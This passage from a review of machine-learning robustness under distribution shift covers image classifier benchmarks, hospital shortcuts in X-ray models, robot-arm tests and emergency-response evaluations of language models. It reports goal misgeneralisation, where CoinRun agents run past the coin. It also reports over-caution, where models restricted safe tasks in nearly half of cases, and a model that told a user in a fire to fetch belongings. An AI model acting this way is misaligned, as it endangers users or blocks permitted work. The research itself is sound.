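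They had to separate the effect of unfamiliar conditions from that of harder pictures. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, for instance, and densely packed ears are difficult to count wherever the classifier trained. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore gave the same test pictures to two classifiers, one whose training included the new conditions and one whose training did not. Elsewhere they compared a single classifier's results on old and new pictures, which leaves some room for a difference in difficulty. Five of the image tasks gave these results:

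| Task | What changes | Compared on the same new pictures? | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in automatic wildlife photographs | Camera location | No | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | No | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identifying genetic changes in cells | Laboratory batch | Yes | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Detecting ears of wheat | Region | Yes | 63.3 | 49.6 |
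| Identifying land use from satellites | Year; worst region counts | Yes | 48.6 | 32.3 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on the wildlife task, which uses a measure that gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets because the drops in performance were large. They left out other practical shifts they had examined that caused no appreciable drop, including one in which software for automated driving had to recognise objects in new locations. WILDS is good evidence that ordinary changes of place and time can seriously reduce performance, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

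### When the old score predicts the new one

The straight line in the ImageNetV2 results turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested each in familiar and new conditions. They plotted each model's accuracy in new conditions against its accuracy in familiar ones, stretching both scales near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder to achieve. The models usually fell close to a line.

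The measure of fit, R², is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line. It was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2, 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images from WILDS and 0.990 for 790 models on pictures with added fog. Training a model for longer, making it larger or giving it more examples of the same kind moved it along the line but not away from it. Models that had first trained on a different, broader collection only sometimes left the line.

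This is far more regular than the theory would lead one to expect. The total variation bound permits the two accuracies to differ by any amount up to the distance between the distributions, so two models with the same old score could have very different new ones. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified case in which a line does appear. Suppose each picture is a point in a space with d dimensions, and the pictures of two classes form two round clouds. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their width by γ and also displaces them in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary,

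Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With α / γ = 0.7, the value in their simulation, an old accuracy of 95% corresponds to a new one of about 87.5%, and 99% to about 95%. The approximation improves as d grows, because in a space with very many dimensions a random displacement almost always misses the few directions that the classifier uses. An attacker who knew the classifier would choose one of those directions, and the line would then break down.

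If the line holds, developers who look only at scores on the old test will usually pick the right model, and their improvements will carry over to the new conditions, but they will overestimate how well the model will do there. For example, a classifier that scores 80% on the old test will probably score about 69% on ImageNetV2. To predict the drop, developers need the line's slope and position, which they can find only by testing several models on labelled pictures from the new conditions.

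### Where the relation breaks or reverses

Developers also need to know whether accuracy on familiar data has a linear relationship with accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues found no such relationship in the tumour task from WILDS. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new one. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Training on altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. A developer who chose the model with the highest accuracy at the familiar hospitals could not tell from that score whether it would work well at the new one.

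These models differed in design as well as in their random starting values. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) isolated the role of chance by training models that were identical except for the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices a computer makes during training. The models scored similarly on the usual test but differed on stress tests, which measure how a model performs under particular changes to its input.

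Even simple noise can weaken the relation. When Miller and colleagues added independent random specks to CIFAR-10 pictures, R² fell to 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together. Someone looking at the pictures might not expect this difference to matter so much.

The relation can also reverse, so that models that score better in the original conditions do worse in new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that two common flaws are enough to cause this: wrong labels in the training data and many features that are irrelevant to the answer. To fit a wrongly labelled picture, a network has to rely on some irrelevant detail in it, and such details can mislead the network when conditions change. The paper proves that these flaws can force a simple linear classifier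 to make a large error in new conditions. Shortcuts make matters worse because they tend to keep networks from learning more complicated features that would have remained reliable.

### How researchers found a shortcut in chest X-rays

Medical imaging provides the clearest examples of shortcuts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained and tested neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored the neural networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

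Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. It scored 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on patients in Indiana, a drop that could have many causes. But when they tested it on each of the two original hospitals separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It was much better at ranking patients from the two hospitals against each other than at ranking patients within either one.

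At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A model that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the combined test. A network could therefore do well by working out which hospital an X-ray came from.

The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. A map of the regions that influenced its answers highlighted a metal token that technicians place near the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But covering the token would not have hidden the hospital's identity. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

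So far, the evidence showed that a pneumonia network could use the hospital as a shortcut. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
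|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on the familiar test, but it did no better on the Indiana test. A developer who looked only at the familiar test would have chosen the last network, which relied most on the shortcut.

The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those scores are uncertain by nearly plus or minus 0.1, and the apparent decline there might be partly chance. The gap between the familiar and unfamiliar scores in the last two rows is too large to dismiss as chance. Networks trained at a single hospital did worse at each other's hospitals, but their decline in Indiana was not statistically significant. Labelling practices also differed, and the Mount Sinai labels marked pneumonia as present even when a radiologist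 only mentioned it as a possibility.

### COVID-19 and the limits of a second hospital

Two years later, during the pandemic, researchers rushed to build systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and some reported high accuracy. Many had trained their systems on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so the systems could tell the two apart by any visible difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this arrangement by combining 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific articles and websites, with more than 112,000 negative ones from the NIH. Their network did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

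DeGrave and colleagues then tried to rule out innocent explanations for the gap. They tested simpler models in case the network was too complex, but these did no better. The published X-rays might also have shown more severe disease, since many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs. The team relabelled the Spanish X-rays so that only those with signs visible to a radiologist counted as positive, and the gap remained.

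To see what the network relied on, the researchers calculated how much each pixel contributed to its output. The lungs sometimes mattered, but so did the left-right markers, arrows that authors had drawn on their figures, and the edges of the picture. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed markers and altered the borders.

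These methods suggest which features matter, but editing the pictures is a stronger test. The researchers took one positive and one negative X-ray and swapped their left-right markers. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative patient and fell almost 300-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. In another X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the odds sharply.

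A test at another hospital exposed this problem, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that such a test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Their networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either might correlate with COVID-19 at both. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network might learn to detect the tube rather than the collapse. It could then do well on past X-rays from every hospital and still fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube.

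Later work has tried to find shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic system. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that can each recognise only a specific irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of them can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method found such shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, and none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that the networks were not trained to recognise. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* says that more data does not reliably solve the problem, and that shortcuts are a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found so few clinically usable systems.

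### A failure with no change of hospital

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) suggests that standard methods can still leave a network dependent on a narrow set of features. The researchers photographed slices of prostate tissue in two ways. One set of pictures showed the tissue after ordinary staining, and the other recorded how it absorbed ten bands of infrared light, which provides more chemical information. They trained a ResNet-50, the design that had scored 76.7 on ImageNet-C seven years earlier, to find tumours in each set and tested it on new patients.

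The infrared network was less accurate than the one for stained pictures, at 76.4% compared with 83.9%. But when another network converted the infrared pictures into imitation stained ones, a classifier trained on the imitations reached 83.2%, so missing information in the infrared pictures did not cause the gap.

To find the cause, the researchers removed all spatial detail from the infrared pictures, leaving only the equivalent of an average colour, and trained the network again. Its accuracy changed by less than half a point, whereas the same treatment reduced accuracy on the stained pictures by more than 20 points. The infrared network had therefore learned almost nothing from the shapes of the cells. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules, and report that current methods for making networks more robust did not solve the problem. Those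 methods were mostly developed on everyday photographs.

The patients in this test came from the same collection as those in training, so the test did not measure the effect of changing hospital or equipment. It is relevant because an accuracy of 76.4% might have looked respectable without the stained pictures for comparison. A network that relies only on average colour could presumably fail with a microscope that records colours differently.

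### Shifts that somebody thought of

In nearly all of these experiments, a researcher chose the change in conditions. ImageNet-C, for example, contains fog, frost and snow because its designers thought of them. It doesn't contain smoke, which a developer could easily add, but only after anticipating that a classifier might have to recognize objects through it.

A good result on the changes included in a test is limited evidence about other changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on one kind of blur did not learn to handle other kinds. Koh and colleagues point out that classifiers can handle damaged pictures well and still do badly on a new dataset, and that a training method that improves results on a standard image test can consistently worsen them on satellite images. They also restricted WILDS to shifts they thought a system could learn to handle.

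The tests also usually use the same categories as the training data. Every picture in ImageNetV2 belongs to a category the classifier was trained on, so the test cannot show how the classifier would respond to a new kind of object.

Researchers sometimes find a difference in their data that they had not planned for. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether an X-ray came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and it was right every time. They had to look through the images by hand to discover that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed.

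## Experiments on robots and simulated agents

A robot in an unfamiliar situation has to keep acting, and each movement changes what its sensors receive next, whereas an image classifier given an unfamiliar picture can at worst mislabel it. Experimenters can therefore measure the drop in a robot's score and also see whether it acts ineptly in new conditions or works skilfully towards an outcome nobody wanted.

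### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game for measuring how well a trained agent (a program that chooses actions) copes with levels it has never played. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right, which provides the only reward. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on one large batch and test it on another.

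In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game that was designed to test generalisation but always placed the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

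An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, which makes it hard to say how often the agents went wrong. Langosco and colleagues estimated the rate of these accidents by treating the coin as invisible. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), gives figures for a similar test. An agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but the accidental rate was 55.50%. The paper suggests that the remaining 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

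Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. Let τ be a record of everything the agent did in a new environment. They compare two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability that an agent pursuing a goal would behave that way, averaged over the goals it might have. The right side is the probability that a policy with no goal would do so, averaged over such policies. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward and the inequality holds on average. A robot that tumbles on a burning staircase would probably not meet this definition, while one that climbs steadily into the flames would, because the goal of reaching the top explains its movements well.

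The definition does not specify which goal the agent has learned. In CoinRun, an agent trying to move right and an agent trying to reach the tall wall would behave the same way on ordinary levels. Further experiments suggested that the agent had learned to move right.

### What moving the coin in training changed

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin, and doing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another version of the experiment, in which training coins could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level. The resulting agent could collect coins from any part of a level.

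These results are encouraging, because neither remedy required training to match the test conditions. However, most real emergencies occur far less than 2% of the time. If one climb in 10 million involves a fire, a robot dog's makers would have to make fires 200,000 times more common in training than in real use to reach that share. Other kinds of variety may not help. The ordinary CoinRun levels varied widely in layout and difficulty, which taught agents to survive new levels but not that the coin mattered.

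Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions necessary for a goal to misgeneralise. Training has to be varied enough for the agent's skills to work in new situations, and there has to be a proxy, something that accompanies the reward in training but not in those situations. They consider both conditions common in real tasks. If they are right, adding variety that improves an agent's skills but leaves the proxy intact could turn an agent that fails clumsily in new situations into one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

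In some cases, agents keep relying on a proxy even when their training is more varied. When the researchers trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position over a wider area in training helped, but agents still used location as a guide until the area was quite large.

Another experiment shows that the intended goal can be unclear even to an observer. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line then chose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89% of the time. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so their choice depended on tendencies of the network and the training algorithm.

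Agents can also learn to treat a means as an end. In one game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers switched to levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

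### Robot arms that repeat what they practised

The agents in these games are small networks trained from scratch. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Researchers usually compare them on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. By 2025, many models succeeded in over 95% of attempts.

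In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain why such scores are so uninformative. Each test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and definition of success as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by so little that a person can hardly see the change.

The researchers changed the salad dressing task in simple ways. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

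Moving the objects had the most serious effect. OpenVLA, an openly available model, and π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 distance units from its usual place. The newer π0.5, which was trained on more varied data, could handle up to about 0.4 units. In the main tests, models that scored above 90% on standard LIBERO almost always failed when objects were moved or the task was changed slightly, although π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks.

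The models did better when the researchers changed the objects' appearance or reworded the instructions. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this apparent robustness to memorisation. Repainting a bottle, for example, will not affect a model that repeats a practised movement regardless of what is on the table.

Memorisation is a plausible explanation for the failures, but a follow-up from the same group, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), acknowledges that examples like these do not establish it by themselves. For instance, an arm might reach for an object's old location because it has memorised the movement, or because its vision system locates displaced objects badly.

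### Which changes do the most damage

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on the same tasks with a broader set of changes, of seven kinds, and reported drops in success rate from 95% to below 30%. The drops were not this large for every model or every kind of change. The table gives success rates for two of these models and for ABot-M0, a newer model that Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, trained on standard LIBERO and tested with the LIBERO-Plus changes.

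| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 65.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 90.2% |
| Layout of objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 79.1% |

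Cosmetic changes reduced these three models' performance relatively little, but changes in geometry reduced it a great deal. A second camera on the arm's wrist helped a great deal. OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, has one, and a version without it succeeded only 16.8% of the time when the main camera moved. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera working, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks.

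The layout result combines two changes. Adding irrelevant objects to the table hardly affected several of the models, but moving the target sharply reduced success. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually was and could not reliably recognise it elsewhere.

Rewording the instructions reduced the models' success less than most other changes did. To test whether this was because the models understood language well, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success barely changed on one group of tasks, and fell substantially only on the group with long sequences of actions. The researchers then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually still picked up the original object.

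This resembles the CoinRun result. The arm can still grasp and carry a can, but it pursues the wrong outcome. In training, the scene was enough to predict which object the arm should pick up, so the instruction added little. Closing the gripper on empty air is harder to classify, because the arm could be failing at the grasp or competently pursuing a location instead of an object. The success rate does not distinguish the two.

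The models do not always ignore language. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added distracting content to the instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell almost to zero. Most of the other models tested kept more than 60% of their normal success rate. The text therefore influences OpenVLA-OFT's movements, even though the model can often succeed without it. A developer who had tested only blank instructions would have expected distracting text to be harmless.

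### Have the models improved?

ABot-M0's overall results suggest progress since 2025. It completed 96.75% of attempts at the standard tasks and 80.03% of 10,030 altered ones, without extra training on the alterations. Its average across the seven kinds of change, weighted equally, is 81%, compared with 73% for OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested.

The progress is uneven. ABot-M0 scored higher than every earlier model when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, but with a new camera viewpoint it scored slightly below one of the 2025 models, which had reached 66.4%. Its layout score was only two points higher than OpenVLA-OFT's. Ma and colleagues ran each altered task once, so their results are weak evidence of whether the arm would succeed again in the same conditions. The two teams also ran their tests separately, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

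It matters whether a model was trained on the alterations beforehand. ABot-M0 had no additional training on LIBERO-Plus, but it includes a general vision-language model whose training data probably included many kinds of lighting and backgrounds. Those conditions may therefore have been less new to it than the test's designers intended. Odd starting poses for a robot arm are less likely to appear in that data.

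OpenVLA-OFT+ offers a more direct test, because its training included examples from LIBERO-Plus. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared it with the ordinary version on a new set of alterations. Some were in place from the start, and others occurred while the arm was working. For example, an object might move as the arm reached for it, something might block the camera, or a command might arrive late. The table shows average success rates for five of the 17 models in the study.

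| Model | Standard tasks | Changed before the start | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | 92.1% | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

Training on the older alterations gave OpenVLA-OFT+ no clear advantage on the new ones, although both sets include changes to cameras, objects and the arm's starting position. The comparison covers only eight tasks, and the extra training may have weakened the model on the standard tasks. Still, a developer who saw the model improve on the older alterations could easily have overestimated its ability to handle others.

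In some cases, a change was harder to handle when it came during a task than when it was there from the start. LingBot-VA, which combines control with predictions of how the scene will develop, succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the target location for an object had shifted beforehand, but in only 29.2% when it shifted during the task. The opposite was true of camera changes. The model succeeded in 6.3% of attempts when the change came at the start and 60.8% when it came during the task, possibly because the arm had already done part of the work before the camera moved. On average, changes during a task lowered the 17 models' success rates by 26.5 percentage points.

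### How far a standard score can be trusted

*LIBERO-MOR* disturbed each stage of a robot's operation in turn, including its images, instructions, estimates of its own position, and movements. Chen and colleagues introduced 22 disturbances at three strengths, only during testing, and ran 93,800 attempts in total. Seven models completed 79% to 97% of tasks without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them.

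Obstructing the camera's view did the most damage on average, reducing models' success rate to a third of its normal level. This suggests that robots may perform poorly in smoke, although the test did not include it. Errors in the robot's estimate of its gripper's position were almost as damaging. A delay between choosing a movement and carrying it out cut the success rate roughly in half.

Increasing the strength of a disturbance affected some models much more than others. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success rate with mild motion blur but only 2.2% with strong blur, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at every strength. A test with only mild blur would have made the two models look similar.

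Miller and colleagues found that image classifiers' accuracy in familiar conditions often predicted their accuracy in new ones. The robot results roughly fit this pattern, since the two models with the lowest standard scores in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also did worst after most changes. But when nearly every model scores above 90%, the standard score is a poor guide to which of the better models will cope with changes. In *LIBERO-MOR*, two models both completed 95% of the undisturbed tasks, yet their success rates under disturbance differed by almost eight percentage points.

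The result also depends heavily on which alterations are chosen. π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks after *LIBERO-PRO* moved the objects, 66.7% under the changes that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* made beforehand, and 62.7% under the disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR*. Each figure is an average over a list of alterations that somebody wrote, and some of these would be much more common than others in a real kitchen or warehouse. None of the figures therefore measures success in unfamiliar conditions generally.

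All of these tests took place in simulators, where a failed grasp does no damage. A physical robot can break itself or injure someone when it fails, and a success rate does not measure how harmful the failures are.

### Choosing an exit in a burning building

Tests involving fire mostly examine how a system decides what to do, rather than how well it climbs or grasps. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave language models a multiple-choice question describing a fire in a building and what lay ahead, behind, to the left and to the right. The model had to choose a direction.

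In the easy version, all five language models chose the exit every time. The hard version mentioned that the user's important thesis materials were elsewhere in the building. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit in all 100 trials, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in only 67. In 32 trials it sent the user to fetch the materials, and in one it chose a server room that was not in the description. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, chose the exit 46 times.

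The test repeated the same question 100 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dangerous answer about a third of the time, but this does not show how often it would do so in other fires. GPT-5's perfect score has the same limitation. Both models are also more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

A language model's training text presumably contains plenty of advice about leaving burning buildings. The test was difficult because it combined an emergency with a reason to delay, which is unusual. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the emergency perfectly when there was no such reason. A developer could correctly conclude from that easier version that the model had learned what to do in a fire, but this knowledge did not reliably determine its answer once a reason to delay was added.

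Han and colleagues also tested how models deal with missing information. They drew maps in text characters and marked some squares as unknown. On one map, the only way to the goal led through an unknown square. A model could assume that unknown squares were passable and draw a route, or assume that they were blocked and report that no route existed. Either answer counted as correct if the model kept to its assumption. GPT-5 answered correctly in 93 of 100 trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 56. Some of GPT-5's failures involved diagonal moves, which the instructions prohibited.

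### Rescuing objects from fire and flood

In *HAZARD Challenge*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) placed a simulated humanoid agent in rooms that were burning or flooding and in outdoor scenes with strong wind. Most earlier simulators changed only when the agent acted. Here, conditions get worse whether or not the agent acts, so it has to decide what to save first.

The fire spreads according to simplified physics. At each moment, the simulator updates an object's temperature as

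new temperature = (1 − d) × old temperature + d × temperature of the surroundings

where d controls how quickly heat moves. The temperature of the surroundings is a weighted average of room temperature and the temperatures of other objects, with nearer objects counting for more. An object catches fire when it reaches its ignition point. Fire also spreads across the floor from one small square to the next, and it becomes more likely to spread the longer a square has been burning.

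The agent must carry particular objects to a safe place, such as a bag or shopping cart. It receives camera images with depth, a blurred temperature reading and, in the easier version, labels for what each part of the image contains. An object that starts to burn loses half its value, and the main score is the share of the objects' total value that the agent saves within the time limit.

Zhou and colleagues compared a simple set of rules, a search algorithm, a policy trained by trial and error, and language models that chose among actions such as walking to an object or picking it up. A separate program handled the walking. The language models could consider basic factors such as distance but had trouble accounting for changes in the environment. In a fire, they might choose the nearest object when one slightly farther away was about to burn.

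A high score on HAZARD would not show that a robot is safe in a fire. By default, heat, water and wind do not affect the agent, so it can walk through flames without penalty. The researchers also explored a harder version in which they do affect it. In addition, the task begins with a disaster already under way, and the language models receive a description of it, so they do not have to notice a fire during an ordinary errand or decide whether to abandon the errand.

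In *Multi-scale Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Evolving Environments*, Jang, Rho and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that measures how much its current observation differs from what it has recently seen. It relies on detailed predictions in familiar situations and on more abstract ones in novel situations. They report a modest gain of 1.49 percentage points over the best earlier method in this test's fire scenario. The agent judges novelty only against the current episode, so after several minutes in a burning room it would come to treat the fire as familiar.

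### Six ways to respond to a hazard

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise hazards during ordinary tasks and respond sensibly. A model receives an instruction and either one image or a short sequence showing the task in progress, then chooses one of six responses. The table gives an example of each response for a robot on stairs.

| Response | When it is appropriate | Example |
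|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is acceptable and safe | The stairs are clear |
| Refuse | The request itself is harmful | Someone asks the robot to block a fire exit |
| Clarify | The robot lacks necessary information | The robot must fetch a box, and there are two |
| Constrain | The task is acceptable with precautions | The steps are wet, so the robot must go slowly |
| Recover | Something has gone wrong, but the robot can safely fix it | The robot has missed a step and can try again |
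| Escalate | Safe handling requires a person | Fire has reached the landing |

Questions with a single image offer only the first four options, because recovery and escalation depend on what has already happened. Offering several responses makes the test more informative than a yes-or-no question about safety. A robot that refused to climb wet stairs would avoid an accident but fail to deliver a parcel it could have carried up slowly.

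A complete decision has to pass up to three checks. The model must choose the right response, identify the risk that makes it right, and propose a suitable next action. Claude Opus 5.5 did best among the existing models. It chose the right response for 72.6% of single images, but only 56.1% of its decisions passed every check. On sequences, the figures were 72.4% and 61.5%. GPT-6 Astra came second on single images, where 55.8% of its decisions passed every check, compared with 57.2% on sequences.

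The leading models rarely went ahead when they should have held back. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 4.6% of the relevant single-image cases and 3.4% of the relevant sequences. The models more often restricted tasks that were safe. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks and 42.1% of the safe sequences, and GPT-6 Astra did it in 41.7% and 26.3%. A robot controlled by such a model might stop, ask questions or add precautions on almost half of all clear staircases, which would give its owner a strong incentive to override it.

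Some smaller models had the opposite problem. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model built for robots, interfered with only 1.8% of safe sequences, but it went ahead in 88.3% of the sequences where it should have refused, asked a question, taken precautions or called for help. Either figure alone would give a misleading impression of the model.

Models sometimes recognised a hazard but responded to it poorly. In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling 27.1% of the time after choosing the right response and identifying the risk correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 called for human help in 22.2% of the cases where the robot could have recovered by itself. Such unnecessary calls are tolerable if a person is standing by, but not if nobody can reach the robot, as in a burning building.

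Cui and colleagues also trained two small models on 40,000 examples of similar situations. After training, the larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, made complete decisions on 27.4% of sequences, up from 13.1%, and stopped going ahead in cases that required intervention. However, it also restricted 71.9% of safe sequences, up from 47.4%, and called for help unnecessarily in 55.6% of recoverable cases, up from 7.1%. Much of what it learned was to be more cautious in general, which is easier than learning when caution is needed.

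### From a written answer to a moving robot

The images in *EmbodiSafety* come from a video generator, because staging dangerous events with robots would be unsafe or impractical. Artificial scenes can contain unrealistic details, and a language model both wrote the scenarios and checked the images. Five experts also reviewed the examples. Three others judged a sample without seeing the intended answers, and their majority view matched the intended answer in over 90% of it.

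GPT-5 judged the models' explanations and proposed actions. It agreed with human judges about 93% of the time, and replacing it with another model changed the scores of five tested models by at most 1.5 points. Using a machine judge therefore does not explain why the best models fail on around four in ten decisions.

The wording of the instructions may be a bigger weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol made complete decisions in 50.3% of the single-image cases when it could see the scene and in 32.3% when it had no image, so its score partly reflects what it could infer from the wording. In a real fire, an instruction such as "take this parcel upstairs" would give no clue that anything was wrong.

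In the evacuation test and *EmbodiSafety*, the models produced text, and in HAZARD the agent moved only inside a simulator. None of these tests involved a physical robot, which must also act on a correct decision in time. In *Butter-Bench*, the robot's controller identified the stairs as a danger and then drove the robot over the edge.

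## Experiments on language models

A large language model learns by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The leading developers disclose little about their training text, so outsiders cannot be certain which questions are out of distribution for a model.

Test scores are hard to interpret when a model's training data is undisclosed. A model that answers correctly may have been trained on the question, because test questions often end up on the web and from there in training text. Wrong answers may be due to the question's difficulty rather than its unfamiliarity. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four such models and acknowledged that they could never be certain how rare a condition had been in the training data.

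Researchers have tried to get around this problem by altering familiar tasks, training small models on data they control, and inventing new tasks.

### Addition in base 9

Wu and colleagues took 11 tasks that language models did fairly well and, in each, changed a rule that people normally take for granted. The method for solving each task stayed the same, so a model should do about as well as before unless it relies on typical answers instead of the method.

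One task was to add two-digit numbers in a base other than 10. In base 10, 27 + 35 = 62. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and one carries at nine instead of ten. So 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, and 27 + 35 = 63. The table shows how often GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, was right.

| Base | Answered directly | Worked step by step | Step by step, after 16 solved examples |
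|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

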